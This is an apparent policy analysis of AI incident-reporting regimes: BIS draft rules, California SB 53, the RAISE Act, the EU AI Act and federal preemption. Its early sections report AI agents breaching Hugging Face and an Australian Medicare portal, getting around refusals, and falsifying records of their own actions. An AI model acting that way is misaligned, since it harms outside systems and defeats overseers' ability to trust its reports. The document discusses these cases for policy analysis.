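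The government first heard of the intrusion from the victim, Hugging Face. The company said in its 16 July disclosure that it had reported the intrusion to law enforcement, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. CTech's *OpenAI took days to realize its own AI agent breached Hugging Face*, which relays a Reuters investigation, says that Hugging Face had contacted the FBI before OpenAI alerted it. OpenAI told Reuters that the news agency's reporting contained "several inaccuracies" but would not specify them.

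On 31 July the Republican chairman and the senior Democrat of a House cybersecurity subcommittee wrote to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, asking for a briefing. Their letter, posted by House Homeland Security Committee Democrats (2026), cites press articles and OpenAI's blog for its account of the incident. The rule would not have helped them much, because BIS would have had to keep companies' answers confidential.

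Officials had another way to get answers. OpenAI was then pressing for US government approval to release its most powerful model, according to Axios' *OpenAI's agents hacked second account during model testing* (2026). A company seeking approval has a stronger reason to be forthcoming than one filling in a questionnaire.

**What the August answers could have added.** BIS would have sent its questions the day after OpenAI's disclosure, so an alert official could have rewritten them to ask about the intrusion. The answers would have been due five days before OpenAI published its technical report. The rule would have gained the government only a little time, but it would have had two other advantages.

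BIS's draft in the Federal Register would have applied to models that a company never releases. A research model carried out most of the intrusion, and OpenAI says that only a small number of its staff used it and that it was never intended for the public. A developer has little reason to publish a system card for such a model because it has no customers to inform, and testing before release does not cover it. The draft based the duty to report on training. This model may or may not have counted, since OpenAI says only that it was comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, a commercial model whose compute it has not published. The draft is also inconsistent. Its introduction limits the duty to models that meet the technical thresholds, but its clause on red-team results covers "any developed dual-use foundation model". On the wider reading, one very large training run anywhere in the company would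 have let BIS ask about all of the company's dangerous models.

The quarterly schedule would also have let BIS follow up. In August OpenAI promised stricter isolation of its research systems and automatic monitoring of its models' reasoning, which it aimed to extend to every workload where a model can use tools. It said the monitoring it has since installed would have alerted its security team more than a day before the intrusion. By 21 November OpenAI would have had to tell BIS, under penalty of law, how far it had got with these changes. No independent investigator has the job of following up on them. Wijk and his colleagues did not examine OpenAI's planned fixes, its own investigation or the earlier incidents in training. OpenAI could redact non-public information from their report, though they say it redacted nothing important beyond what they note.

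The researchers also found that in roughly 7 percent of the transcripts they evaluated, agents had falsified part of the record of their own actions, though always on a small scale. A company could therefore answer BIS honestly from its logs and still be wrong if its models had tampered with them. The researchers found the falsifications because OpenAI gave them more than a thousand transcripts to read, whereas BIS would have received a summary.

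### The Medicare portal

On 18 June 2026, more than three weeks before the Hugging Face intrusion, an OpenAI agent gained unauthorized access to a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. *OpenAI Agent Hacked Australian Medicare Portal, Says Report*, published by Asianet Newsable, reports that the agent was researching public medical spending and opened both public and non-public files. It is not clear whether OpenAI was testing the agent. *Albanese calls OpenAI agent's Medicare breach 'unacceptable'* (Jose and Thomas, 2026) reports that the Australian defence minister said the portal held only aggregated figures on the use of health care, and that OpenAI said its review had found no evidence that the agent reached patient records. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese still called the breach serious, because the agent had found a way around the portal's refusals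 of its requests.

OpenAI says it learned of the case in August, according to *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026). It told Services Australia, the agency responsible for the portal, on 10 September by emailing a public mailbox. The agency did not tell Australia's cyber security center until 15 September, and Albanese's office heard only the following weekend. Albanese announced the breach on 23 September.

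BIS could have asked about the breach under the draft's open-ended fourth topic, which covered safety, reliability and national security. An agent that works around a refusal is clearly a matter of safety and reliability, though the breach of an Australian health statistics website posed little threat to American security. BIS would have had to ask, because the draft did not require OpenAI to report an incident unprompted.

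If BIS had asked on 22 July whether OpenAI's agents had entered any outside systems besides Hugging Face's, the company would have had to answer by 21 August. If OpenAI had found the Medicare case by then, Commerce would have known about it nearly three weeks before Australia did. If BIS had asked only after the October notice, the answer would have been due on 21 November, ten weeks after OpenAI's email to Services Australia.

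Australia would not automatically have benefited if American officials had known early. The DPA's confidentiality rule would probably have kept them from passing on OpenAI's answers, since secrecy about an Australian statistics portal hardly harms American national defense. They could more easily have pressed OpenAI to tell Australia directly, through a better channel than a public mailbox. They might also have learned the full extent of the problem. OpenAI has said it identified activity involving "several Australian government websites and services", and Albanese warned that three other health-related sites may have been affected.

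BIS could have asked these questions without the quarterly rule. Commerce could have sent OpenAI a mandatory survey the day after the company's disclosure, with a deadline of less than 30 days. It could also have sent the same questions to Anthropic, Google and Meta, which Jose and Thomas report have also disclosed that their agents accessed external systems. Nothing public suggests that it did either.

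## What reporting rules exist now?

As of December 2026, the largest AI developers must by law send safety reports to California and the European Commission, and from 1 January 2027 they must also send them to New York. The US federal government has no legal right to such reports. Companies give it early access to some models and have made it a set of promises, but they can withdraw both.

| Arrangement | Who is covered | Trigger | What is reported | To whom | Penalty | Who can end it |
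|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53, since January 2026 | Developers of models above 10^26 operations, with most duties only above $500 million in revenue | Release, incident, quarterly date | Safety framework, test summaries, critical incidents, risks of internal use | The public; the state's Office of Emergency Services | Up to $1 million per violation | California's legislature; Congress could override it |
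| New York RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027 | Much as in California | Release, incident | Much as in California, with incidents due in 72 hours | The public; an office in the Department of Financial Services | Up to $1 million, then $3 million | New York's legislature; Congress could override it |
| Illinois SB 315 | Large developers | Much as in California | Much as in California, plus independent audits from 2028 | The public; the state | Civil penalties | Illinois's legislature; Congress could override it |
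| EU AI Act, enforceable since 2 August 2026 | Developers offering models above 10^25 operations in the EU | Reaching the threshold or expecting to; incident | Notice of the model, test records, serious incidents | European Commission | Up to 3 percent of world revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher | European Parliament and Council |
| CAISI testing agreements | Companies that sign | None fixed by law | Access to models | CAISI | None | Either side |
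| June 2026 order | Developers that volunteer | Advanced cyber capability | Access for up to 30 days | Federal agencies | None | The president |
| White House accord, 29 September 2026 | Six signatories | Agreed dates | Progress on controls and audits | Mainly each company's own board | None | Any signatory, for itself |

### California

California Governor Gavin Newsom signed Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) on 29 September 2025, eight months after the revocation. The law uses Biden's threshold of 10^26 operations. Under the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a developer must add the computing for fine-tuning and reinforcement learning to that of the original run. The BIS draft counted each run separately, so a developer might have stayed under its threshold even if the combined total exceeded it.

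Most duties fall on "large" developers, which together with their affiliates had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. Such a company must:

- publish a safety framework and follow it, covering among other things how it decides that a capability is dangerous and how it secures unreleased model weights;
- publish, no later than the release of each new model, a summary of its risk assessments, their results and the part outside evaluators played;
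- send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of the catastrophic risks from its own internal use of its models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule that it chooses;
- report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger.

Smaller developers above the compute threshold owe incident reports and a much shorter document at release.

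Under BIS's draft, xAI's test results for Grok 4 would have been due six weeks after the launch. A large developer that published its results that late today would break California law. But it only has to publish summaries, and it may redact them to protect trade secrets, security or public safety if it explains the redactions and keeps the full text for five years.

SB 53 also legally requires a large developer to comply with its own published framework. In September 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking this rule. The group says OpenAI committed to publishing risk assessments, including for loss of control, but released its Astra models without doing so (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*). Only the attorney general can sue for the penalty. A company could avoid such accusations by promising less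 in its next framework, although it would have to publish the change and its reasons within 30 days.

California officials said the Hugging Face intrusion did not meet SB 53's threshold for reporting an incident, according to Pho (2026), in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*. That is a fair reading of the law, because an incident generally has to involve death or injury, or harm from a catastrophe. The law defines a catastrophe as more than 50 people killed or seriously hurt or more than $1 billion in damage. The one exception is when a model deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test meant to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

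Nobody was hurt at Hugging Face. The deception clause might have applied, since Wijk and colleagues found agents falsifying records of their own actions, but the state would have had to show that these small falsifications made a billion-dollar disaster more likely. If the incident had counted, OpenAI would have had to report it by 4 August, 15 days after it found the connection. The BIS draft would have set a later deadline of 21 August.

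Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, thinks Governor Newsom should have signed Wiener's earlier bill, SB 1047, instead of vetoing it in 2024. SB 1047 counted a model acting on its own as an incident if this demonstrably raised the risk of critical harm. That definition would have been easier to apply to the July intrusion, though lawyers would still have argued about whether the risk had risen.

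In August, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53 by requiring monitoring of models during training and evaluation (Chen, 2026, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*). *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report by Ziosi et al. (2026), concludes that California must ensure the government receives enough information about serious incidents. The report treats SB 53 as a way to produce evidence for later policy, which is close to how Ben Buchanan defended Biden's order.

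On 16 November 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the intrusion under older laws. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* describes the claims as public nuisance and unfair competition. Bonta counts 80 known incidents. *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (Bonk, 2026) reports that the suit seeks $2,500 per violation. That would total $200,000 if each incident were one violation, though the state may count differently. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out over a problem every major laboratory has found. The state may learn more from the lawsuit than it has from SB 53, because a plaintiff can demand internal documents.

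### New York and Illinois

The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* compared the California law with New York's RAISE Act, as it stood in late 2025, for signs of where American policy was heading. New York's governor then agreed to amendments that brought the Act closer to California's law. The main differences are that New York will give developers 72 hours to report a critical incident, rather than California's 15 days, and will have a standing supervisor. This will be a new office inside the Department of Financial Services, with which large developers must register.

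Illinois followed with SB 315, which adds independent audits from 2028. An auditor can check whether a company ran the tests it claims to have run. Companies would have assessed themselves under the 2023 order, and they still largely do under SB 53, although it requires them to describe how they use outside evaluators.

### The European Union

The EU's threshold is one-tenth of the one in Biden's order. Under Article 51 of the AI Act, a general-purpose model is presumed to have "high-impact capabilities", and therefore to pose a "systemic risk", if its training took more than 10^25 operations. At $2 per hour for an H100, that much computing costs about $14 million. EU negotiators settled on the number in December 2023, when GPT-4, at roughly 2 × 10^25, was the leading model on sale. The EU threshold therefore covered the strongest models of the time, which were all below Biden's.

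A developer whose model exceeds the threshold can argue that it poses no such risk, and the Commission can reject the argument. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, using criteria such as its capabilities and number of users. This partly answers Sara Hooker's objection to compute thresholds, because DeepSeek's R1, at about 3 × 10^24 operations, could still come under the rules. The Commission's 2025 guidelines also count the compute used to generate synthetic training data, while Biden and BIS had left open whether to count it.

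A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold or of learning that it will. The guidelines tell developers to estimate their compute before the main training run, so the Commission should hear of many large runs before they start. The developer must then test the model, including with adversarial testing, reduce the risks it finds, protect the model and its physical infrastructure, and report serious incidents without undue delay.

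These duties began on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026, twenty days after the Hugging Face intrusion ended. It can now demand documents, test a model itself and order the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall it. No American official could order a developer to do any of those last three things under the 2023 order. The maximum fine for a company with $20 billion in revenue is $600 million, compared with $1 million per violation in California.

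The Act covers only models that companies place on the EU market, so it probably doesn't cover a research model that a company keeps to itself. Models on sale before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. Meta refused to sign the EU's voluntary code of practice, which sets out one way to comply, so it has to show compliance by other means. The Commission must keep what it learns confidential, so a company's notice to the Commission does not inform the US government.

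### What Washington receives if companies agree

CAISI, the testing center at the Commerce Department, is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*. It works through agreements that companies can leave, like those OpenAI and Anthropic signed in 2024.

The center has at least made progress on comparing models. With Scale AI, a data company, it developed DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions whose answers could be used for peaceful or harmful purposes. Scale tested about 30 leading models, which were generally about 50 percent accurate, with the best reaching 67 percent. Scale has kept the questions private, so developers cannot train on them. BIS would have lacked a common test like this if each company had reported its own experiments.

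But the center has stopped publishing assessments, has no permanent head and reports informally to a White House office, according to HeadTopics' *U.S. AI Safety Center CAISSI Halts Public Research Amid Leadership Void*, a repost of another outlet's story. One director lost the job within days of starting in April, and the next resigned after a few months.

On 2 June 2026 Trump signed an order inviting developers to show the government their most capable models before release. According to the law firm Alston & Bird, the director of the National Security Agency decides which models are "covered frontier models" using a classified test of advanced cyber abilities. Unlike under Biden's approach, a developer cannot tell from its own compute whether a model is covered, though it may ask, and only hacking ability counts. A model that was unusually helpful with pathogens but mediocre at finding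 software flaws would therefore not qualify.

Press accounts usually describe the access as lasting up to 30 days before public release. Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers* describes it more narrowly, as up to 30 days before the model's release to "other trusted partners", who would use it early to strengthen the security of critical infrastructure. General release could come later. Under either version, a developer can decline to provide access.

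Trump planned to sign a broader order on 21 May but postponed it because he disliked "certain aspects", reportedly after calls from David Sacks and other technology leaders, according to Mitchell (2026), in *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats*. That draft allowed a longer review than the signed order does, of up to 90 days, according to the law firm Morgan Lewis (2026). The review was voluntary in the draft too, according to The Washington Times (2026), although some reports made it sound compulsory. The signed order also disclaims any licensing scheme, according to another law firm, Davis Wright Tremaine (2026).

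Washington Examiner's *Trump signs AI order creating voluntary system for early government access* (2026) names the Treasury, the National Security Agency, the cybersecurity agency CISA and NIST among the agencies that had 60 days to design the details of the voluntary testing framework. Wang's *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* (2026) reports that the White House announced on 3 August that the framework was final but did not disclose the document, the test measures or a start date. The framework was still secret five weeks later, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026), so outsiders cannot tell how many models the government has seen under it. Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026) suggests that the framework could become the basis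 for firmer federal oversight. That is possible, but Trump's denial of any licensing power would first have to be reversed.

In an accord on 29 September, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceX, which now owns xAI, promised the White House to police their own models. They agreed on dates at a meeting on 3 December. By 31 December 2026 each company is to form an internal team, hire an outside auditor and announce how it will keep models from reaching computer systems "in unexpected ways", according to Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. By 31 January 2027 each should have minimum standards in place, and an independent committee of its board should aim to review compliance.

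None of these milestones is a report to the government, but the outside auditors could still matter a good deal. OpenAI has signed up Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, and says they will get access to some of the same internal material as its own researchers, including source code, training data and unfinished models, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. That is much deeper access than BIS proposed. METR will examine alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. But OpenAI picked the evaluators and can end the arrangement. Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) argues that nobody should accept AI's high-stakes outputs on "institutional faith" without verifiable evidence.

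Voluntary access to models can easily become uncertain, as it did in Britain. The country's AI Security Institute tests models before release under agreements with developers, but in September 2026 it said Anthropic had made clear that nobody outside the United States had access to its Mythos 5.1 model. The White House had reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from British testers until an American review was complete, according to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*. The institute has since been testing other models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon.

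### The 2023 order's list, item by item

Biden wanted four kinds of information for the federal government. Other authorities now collect parts of it.

| Item in the 2023 order | California and New York | European Commission | US federal government, by right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planned training runs | Nothing | Notice once the developer knows the run will pass 10^25 operations | Nothing |
| Security and ownership of model weights | A public description of security practices | Documents on request, and a duty to protect the model | Nothing |
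| Red-team results | Public summaries at release | Full test records on request | Nothing |
| Large computing clusters | Nothing | The computing used for a given model | Nothing |

American authorities have lost the most information about planned training runs. Under California's SB 53, a company becomes a frontier developer when it begins training a large enough model, but it does not have to tell the state that training has begun. The state learns about the model when the company releases it, when a serious incident occurs, or when the company summarizes the risks of using it internally.

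Anyone can read how a developer says it protects its model weights, whereas BIS would have kept developers' answers confidential. But BIS could have asked follow-up questions and expected more candid replies than a company would publish on its website. SB 53 does not require developers to disclose who owns or holds the weights.

State rules work best for red-team results, which are reported on time and made public. For internal models, the quarterly summaries sent to the Office of Emergency Services partly replace what BIS might have asked for. Only a few people in the office are allowed to see these summaries, and they are exempt from the state's public records law.

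No authority in the table requires a company to report a computing cluster just for having one. BIS's November 2026 export rule gives the agency some information about large foreign data centers that buy advanced American chips, but a company can build a cluster of any size in the United States without telling the Commerce Department.

The federal government can also receive information in a few other ways. California is allowed, but not required, to share incident reports and whistleblower reports with it after weighing trade secrets and security. California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) also forbids developers to punish certain employees who take evidence of catastrophic danger to a federal authority. Commerce could restore reporting of all four items with a DPA survey, but it does not appear to have sent one to AI developers since January 2024.

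### The federal attempt to override state laws

Most AI reporting rules in the United States now come from state laws, and the Trump administration wants far fewer of them. Trump's allies in Congress first tried to impose a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws, but the Senate removed it from a budget bill by 99 votes to 1 on 1 July 2025, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). The Federal Communications Commission then suggested that it might override state laws. In December 2025, California Attorney General Bonta joined 23 other attorneys general in opposing this, according to his office's *Attorney General Bonta Opposes FCC's Inquiry into State AI Preemption* (2025).

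On 11 December 2025 Trump signed Executive Order 14365. He told the attorney general to set up a task force solely to challenge state AI laws in court, and he made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some of the funding from a federal broadband program. An executive order cannot repeal a state statute, so its effect on those laws depends on whether judges agree with the task force or states give in to the pressure.

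White House pressure has worked in Utah, where HB 286 would have required developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations to report safety incidents within 15 days. The bill had cleared a House committee without dissent, but in February 2026 the White House told the state senate's Republican leader that it was "unfixable", and it died in the Senate (Broadband Breakfast, *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'*, 2026). Its Republican sponsor, Doug Fiefia, plans to bring it back (Keith, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, 2026).

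xAI and the Justice Department both sued over Colorado's broad 2024 AI law, and the state replaced it with a weaker one before any court ruled. On 1 July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission asked for comment on a draft statement that federal law already overrides rules like Colorado's where the two conflict. The privacy group EPIC replied that the commission has no power to override state law (Broadband Breakfast, *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI*, 2026). Neither the old Colorado law nor the draft statement concerned frontier-risk reporting, so they are only indirect evidence of how SB 53 would fare.

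In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, circulated a draft bill that would have overridden state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Fiefia, who said in December that "three years is a lifetime in AI", was one of more than 200 state lawmakers who signed a letter against such a freeze.

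On 23 July Obernolte and Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, which covers developers of models above 10^26 operations. According to Broadband Breakfast, section 9(b) would bar states from placing "new substantive obligations" on developers to disclose risks, undergo outside audits or report incidents, which are the subjects of SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315. A court could read "new" to spare SB 53, which is already in force, but block the Illinois audits that begin in 2028.

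Trahan has since changed her proposal so that the federal rules would be a minimum and stricter state laws would survive, according to her 19 November summary. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that she may proceed without Obernolte, who has not agreed to the changes, and that the new version would expand incident reporting and add audits for AI systems that help build their successors. She had not released the full text by the end of November.

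Matt Schruers, who heads the industry association CCIA, wants one consistent standard for all 50 states and says that uneven rules hurt small companies most. That objection is weak against SB 53 itself, whose main duties start at $500 million in revenue, but stronger against several states each writing their own deadlines and definitions, as New York has begun to do. California has partly prepared for a single standard, since its Office of Emergency Services may accept compliance with an equivalent federal incident-reporting rule in place of its own.

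The effect of overriding the state laws would depend on how it was done. If the task force persuaded a court to strike them down, American companies would lose their legal reporting duties, and no federal duties would replace them. Section 9(b), as Obernolte and Trahan introduced it, would make reporting a federal matter, give the federal government the statute it now lacks, and bar states from going further. Trahan's proposed federal minimum would entitle federal officials to reports and leave California and New York free to require more.

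The current bill expires when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027. Democrats will then control both chambers, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. That is enough to pass a floor in the House, but ending a Senate filibuster takes 60 votes, and overriding a veto takes 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate. A Democratic bill will therefore need Republican votes and probably Trump's signature.

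## What would a continued Biden-era policy have added?

If Kamala Harris had won the 2024 election and kept the 2023 order, the largest AI developers would probably now be reporting to BIS every quarter. They would probably also need an export license to send copies of their best closed models (those whose weights they keep private) to most countries. A legal duty to test models before release is much less likely, as is a government power to block releases.

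Any answer is a guess, but the evidence is stronger for some measures than for others. Commerce had published two draft rules before Biden left office. In his last week, his administration also issued a rule on chip and model exports and an order on data centers, both of which officials had hinted at in public. Mandatory testing, licensing and a statute for the AI Safety Institute never got beyond proposals. Whether a measure would have been in force by late 2026 depends mostly on whether a statute already authorized it, how long agencies take to do such work, and who would have fought it.

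| Measure | Stage on 20 January 2025 | Legal basis | Time still needed | Opposition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quarterly reporting rule | Draft, comments closed | DPA, open to challenge | Months | Mild, mainly about the burden |
| Cloud customer rule | Draft, comments closed | International Emergency Economic Powers Act | Perhaps a year or more | Strong, from cloud companies |
| AI Diffusion Rule | Issued, with compliance due on 15 May 2025 | Export control law | Four months | Very strong, from chip companies and foreign governments |
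| Order on data centers | Signed | The government's rights as a landlord | Almost three years, until the sites were running | Little |
| Statute for the AI Safety Institute | Bills had expired | None without Congress | Unknown | Some Republicans |
| Mandatory testing or licensing | Proposals | None without Congress | Unknown | Most of the industry, most Republicans |

### What Harris and Biden's officials wanted

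Harris gave few details of what she would do about AI as president, and she seems not to have listed any new duties. According to Fortune (2024), as vice president she called in the heads of Google, Microsoft and other companies within months of ChatGPT's release, which led to the voluntary safety commitments of 2023 and then to Biden's order. In a speech in London in November 2023, she called those commitments a first step and said that without regulation some technology companies put profit ahead of the public. The law firm Mintz (2024) expected her to "protect and build on" the order, with an emphasis on safety, privacy and civil rights. Built In's *What Would a Harris Presidency Have Meant for AI Regulation?* predicted that she would enforce and clarify the existing framework.

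Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo said that companies would have to report each time they trained a new large language model, and she told Reuters in January 2024 that the United States could not let China or hostile groups train models on its cloud. She probably intended to finish both of her department's draft rules.

Ben Buchanan, Biden's AI adviser, gave the fullest account of the administration's plans at CSIS in December 2024, 42 days before it left office. He said that more was coming on energy for data centers and on who could buy American chips, and that many of the vital decisions on AI and chips were "still to come". He announced no new requirements for AI developers. He called the AI Safety Institute "totally non-regulatory" and described the administration's approach as a light touch. He argued that safety standards speed up a technology, as they had for railroads, where trains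 went faster once companies and the government had agreed on standards.

Buchanan had a reason to sound moderate that day, because he was trying to persuade Trump's incoming team to keep as much as possible. But he said much the same in March 2025, when that reason had gone. In the interview excerpted in *The Government Knows AGI Is Coming*, he told Ezra Klein that it was consistent to expect transformative AI within a few years and still have no "14-point plan" for it. He said how far to regulate was a question for whoever governed next. *Nobody knows what to do about AGI*, Understanding AI's response to that interview, observed that many people want policymakers to take very powerful AI seriously, but that it is unclear what this would mean in practice.

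Late in 2025 the podcast host Jordan Schneider asked Buchanan what he would have pushed harder for with more political cover. Buchanan said he would have acted faster against China, with tighter limits on chipmaking equipment and advanced memory and more staff to enforce them (ChinaTalk, *Ben Buchanan on AI and Cyber*, 2026). He also wanted the military and intelligence agencies to adopt AI much faster. He disclosed in the same conversation that he was advising Anthropic and other companies, which might have influenced his views.

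The people most likely to have run AI policy under Harris therefore had firm plans for export controls and government use of AI, and a general intention to keep collecting reports. They had not decided on any requirement beyond reporting.

### How soon Commerce could have finished its drafts

Commerce has finished comparable rules in anything from four months to more than a year.

| Commerce rule | Draft | Binding version | Time |
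|---|---|---|---|
| BIS surveys of industry | March 2015 | July 2015 | About 4 months |
| Chinese and Russian technology in connected cars | September 2024 | January 2025 | Under 4 months |
| Risky foreign technology in US networks | November 2019 | January 2021 | Almost 14 months |
| Quarterly reporting rule | September 2024 | None by 20 January 2025 | Over 4 months |
| Cloud customer rule | January 2024 | None by 20 January 2025 | Almost 12 months |

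BIS had moved quickly on the quarterly reporting rule. In July 2024 the rule was a new entry in the agency's published agenda, at the "prerule" stage, according to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Regulatory Agenda Previews New Emerging Tech, US Persons Controls* (2024). BIS published the draft eight weeks later. The law firm Hinckley Allen's note *Executive Branch Continues to Take Steps to Regulate AI* told clients to expect a final rule "in the coming months".

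Lack of time alone probably doesn't explain why BIS left its AI rule unfinished. BIS published its draft rule on connected cars two weeks after the AI draft and finished it before Trump took office. The car rule was also more complicated, since it banned products from the market and carmakers needed years to change their suppliers. BIS evidently thought the car rule was more urgent.

There may also have been a tactical reason to leave the rule unfinished. Under the Congressional Review Act, Congress could have struck down a rule finished that late with simple majorities and Trump's signature, and BIS could not then have issued a similar one without a new statute. After Trump won the election, an official who hoped a later president would revive AI reporting therefore had some reason to leave the draft alone. If Harris had won, she could have vetoed the resolution, so this reason would not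 have applied.

She would also have removed the deadline, and agencies usually move more slowly without one. BIS would have had to answer the companies' complaints about the schedule and about emailing secrets, but both were easy to fix. A final rule in mid-2025 seems a fair guess. The first notices would then have been due on 15 October 2025, and companies would have sent five rounds by now.

The cloud customer rule would have taken longer. The U.S. Department of Commerce (2021) first requested comments 28 months before the draft. Akin's *Industry Files Comments to Proposed Rule on Malicious Cyber-Enabled Activities* (2024) recorded the close of the second comment period, and nothing further happened in public before the revocation almost nine months later. If Commerce had kept to the pace of the rule on foreign technology in US networks, which rested on the same emergency powers, it would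 have finished in about March 2025.

That is probably too early, because the opposition was much fiercer than for the reporting rule. The i2Coalition (2024), which represents hosting and cloud companies, told Commerce that the draft had "fatal flaws" and that its definition of a cloud service was loose enough to cover almost any online service where users enter information. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, warned in its *Comments to the Department of Commerce Regarding the Use of US IaaS* (2024) that foreign customers would trust American providers less if Washington seemed to be watching them, and said the administration had published little evidence that the identity checks would stop hackers.

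The Bureau of Industry and Security had pointed out that other industries already check their customers' identities. That addresses the complaint that the idea was strange, but not the complaint about evidence. Commerce could most easily have dealt with the opposition by narrowing the identity checks and keeping the reports on very large training runs, which would have affected few customers. A reduced rule like this could have been in force by late 2026, but the odds of that are not much better than even.

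### The AI Diffusion Rule

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) published the AI Diffusion Rule on 13 January 2025, a week before Biden left office. BIS could act that quickly because export control law lets it issue a binding rule at once and take comments afterward. The rule took effect on publication, but BIS gave exporters 120 days, until 15 May, before most of it applied to them.

Most of the rule concerned chips. BIS let close allies buy freely, kept countries such as China cut off, and set quotas for a middle group of all other countries. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025) gives the limits. A small buyer in a middle-group country could have about 1,700 advanced chips without a license. A trusted company from an allied country could keep at most a quarter of its AI computing power outside the allied group,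 and no more than 7 percent in any one country outside it. A trusted company from the middle group could buy the equivalent of 320,000 advanced chips through 2027.

The provision closest to AI safety covered model weights. Exporting the weights of a closed model trained with more than 10^26 operations would have required a license, which BIS would normally have refused. An exception covered users in allied countries. The order's reporting requirement used the same threshold, but the export control went further because it would have restricted what a company could do with its model.

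GPT-4.5 and Grok 3 would very probably have come under the export control on model weights within weeks of its publication, though their developers had no duty to comply until May. OpenAI could still have sold customers in India access to GPT-4.5 over the internet, because answering their questions does not transfer the weights. It would have needed permission to install a copy on an Indian company's servers. The control would therefore have made it harder for weights to end up in poorly protected places, without limiting what the model could do for its users.

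The BIS control on model weights would also have weakened with time. It did not cover open-weight models, or closed models less powerful than the best open one, since restricting these would achieve little when anyone could download the best open model. As companies, including Chinese ones, released better open models, more closed models would have become exempt.

Chip and AI executives said the rule would hold back development, and European Union officials feared losing access to chips. On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, BIS announced that it was rescinding the rule and told its staff not to enforce it. BIS instead issued mostly guidance on spotting buyers who might pass chips to China, according to Akin's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance* (2025). The guidance did not replace the control on weights.

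The Trump administration's Commerce Department later drafted a rule requiring US approval for AI chip exports anywhere in the world, then withdrew it in March 2026, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Withdraws Draft Rule That Called for Global AI Chip Permits* (2026). An official called the draft preliminary. The draft and its withdrawal suggest that in both administrations the idea had support but faced opposition that was hard to overcome.

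Harris would probably have relaxed the quotas, since allies such as Poland had complained about being placed in the middle group. The control on weights would probably have survived, because it cost companies much less and they had mostly objected to the limits on chips. Trump's revocation of the 2023 order did not end that control, because the rule rested on different law. He dropped the rule in a separate decision four months later, so it still belongs in a comparison with continued Biden-era policy.

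### The order on data centers

On 14 January 2025, Biden signed his last large AI order, *Advancing United States Leadership in Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure* (The White House, 2025). It required the Defense and Energy departments each to find at least three federal sites that companies could lease for data centers able to train the most advanced models.

The government would have set conditions in the lease, as any landlord can. Section 4(h) told the two departments to require a company that built on federal land to:

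- follow security standards chosen by Commerce, including for protecting model weights;
- sign an agreement with the AI Safety Institute for joint research and testing of the models developed or run there;
- take part in regular assessments of what those models meant for national security;
- report who was financing the site and the models.

Within a year, the Defense Department was also to issue regulations, with penalties, on protecting the computing hardware at its sites. No law required testing, but the government could require it by contract. A developer that signed such a contract could not have withdrawn from testing whenever it liked, as OpenAI and Anthropic can under their voluntary agreements.

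It applied only to companies that wanted federal land, though. OpenAI's partners built in Abilene and xAI built in Memphis, both on private sites, and a developer that disliked the conditions could have done the same. Biden's target was for construction to begin by 1 January 2026 and for the sites to run at full capacity by the end of 2027. Even if everyone had met those dates, few if any models would have been trained at such a site by now.

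Trump revoked this order in July 2025, and the Energy Department named four sites of its own that month. Under a Harris administration, Biden's order would have mattered more in 2028 than in 2026.

### What needed Congress, and what might not have

Only Congress could have secured the AI Safety Institute's existence or made testing mandatory for everyone. Brookings' *What does the 2024 election mean for the future of AI governance* reports that the Senate held nine forums with experts and produced a roadmap, but that no comprehensive law followed. Scientific American's *How the Next President Will Determine the Future of AI* likewise found many bills but no comprehensive law.

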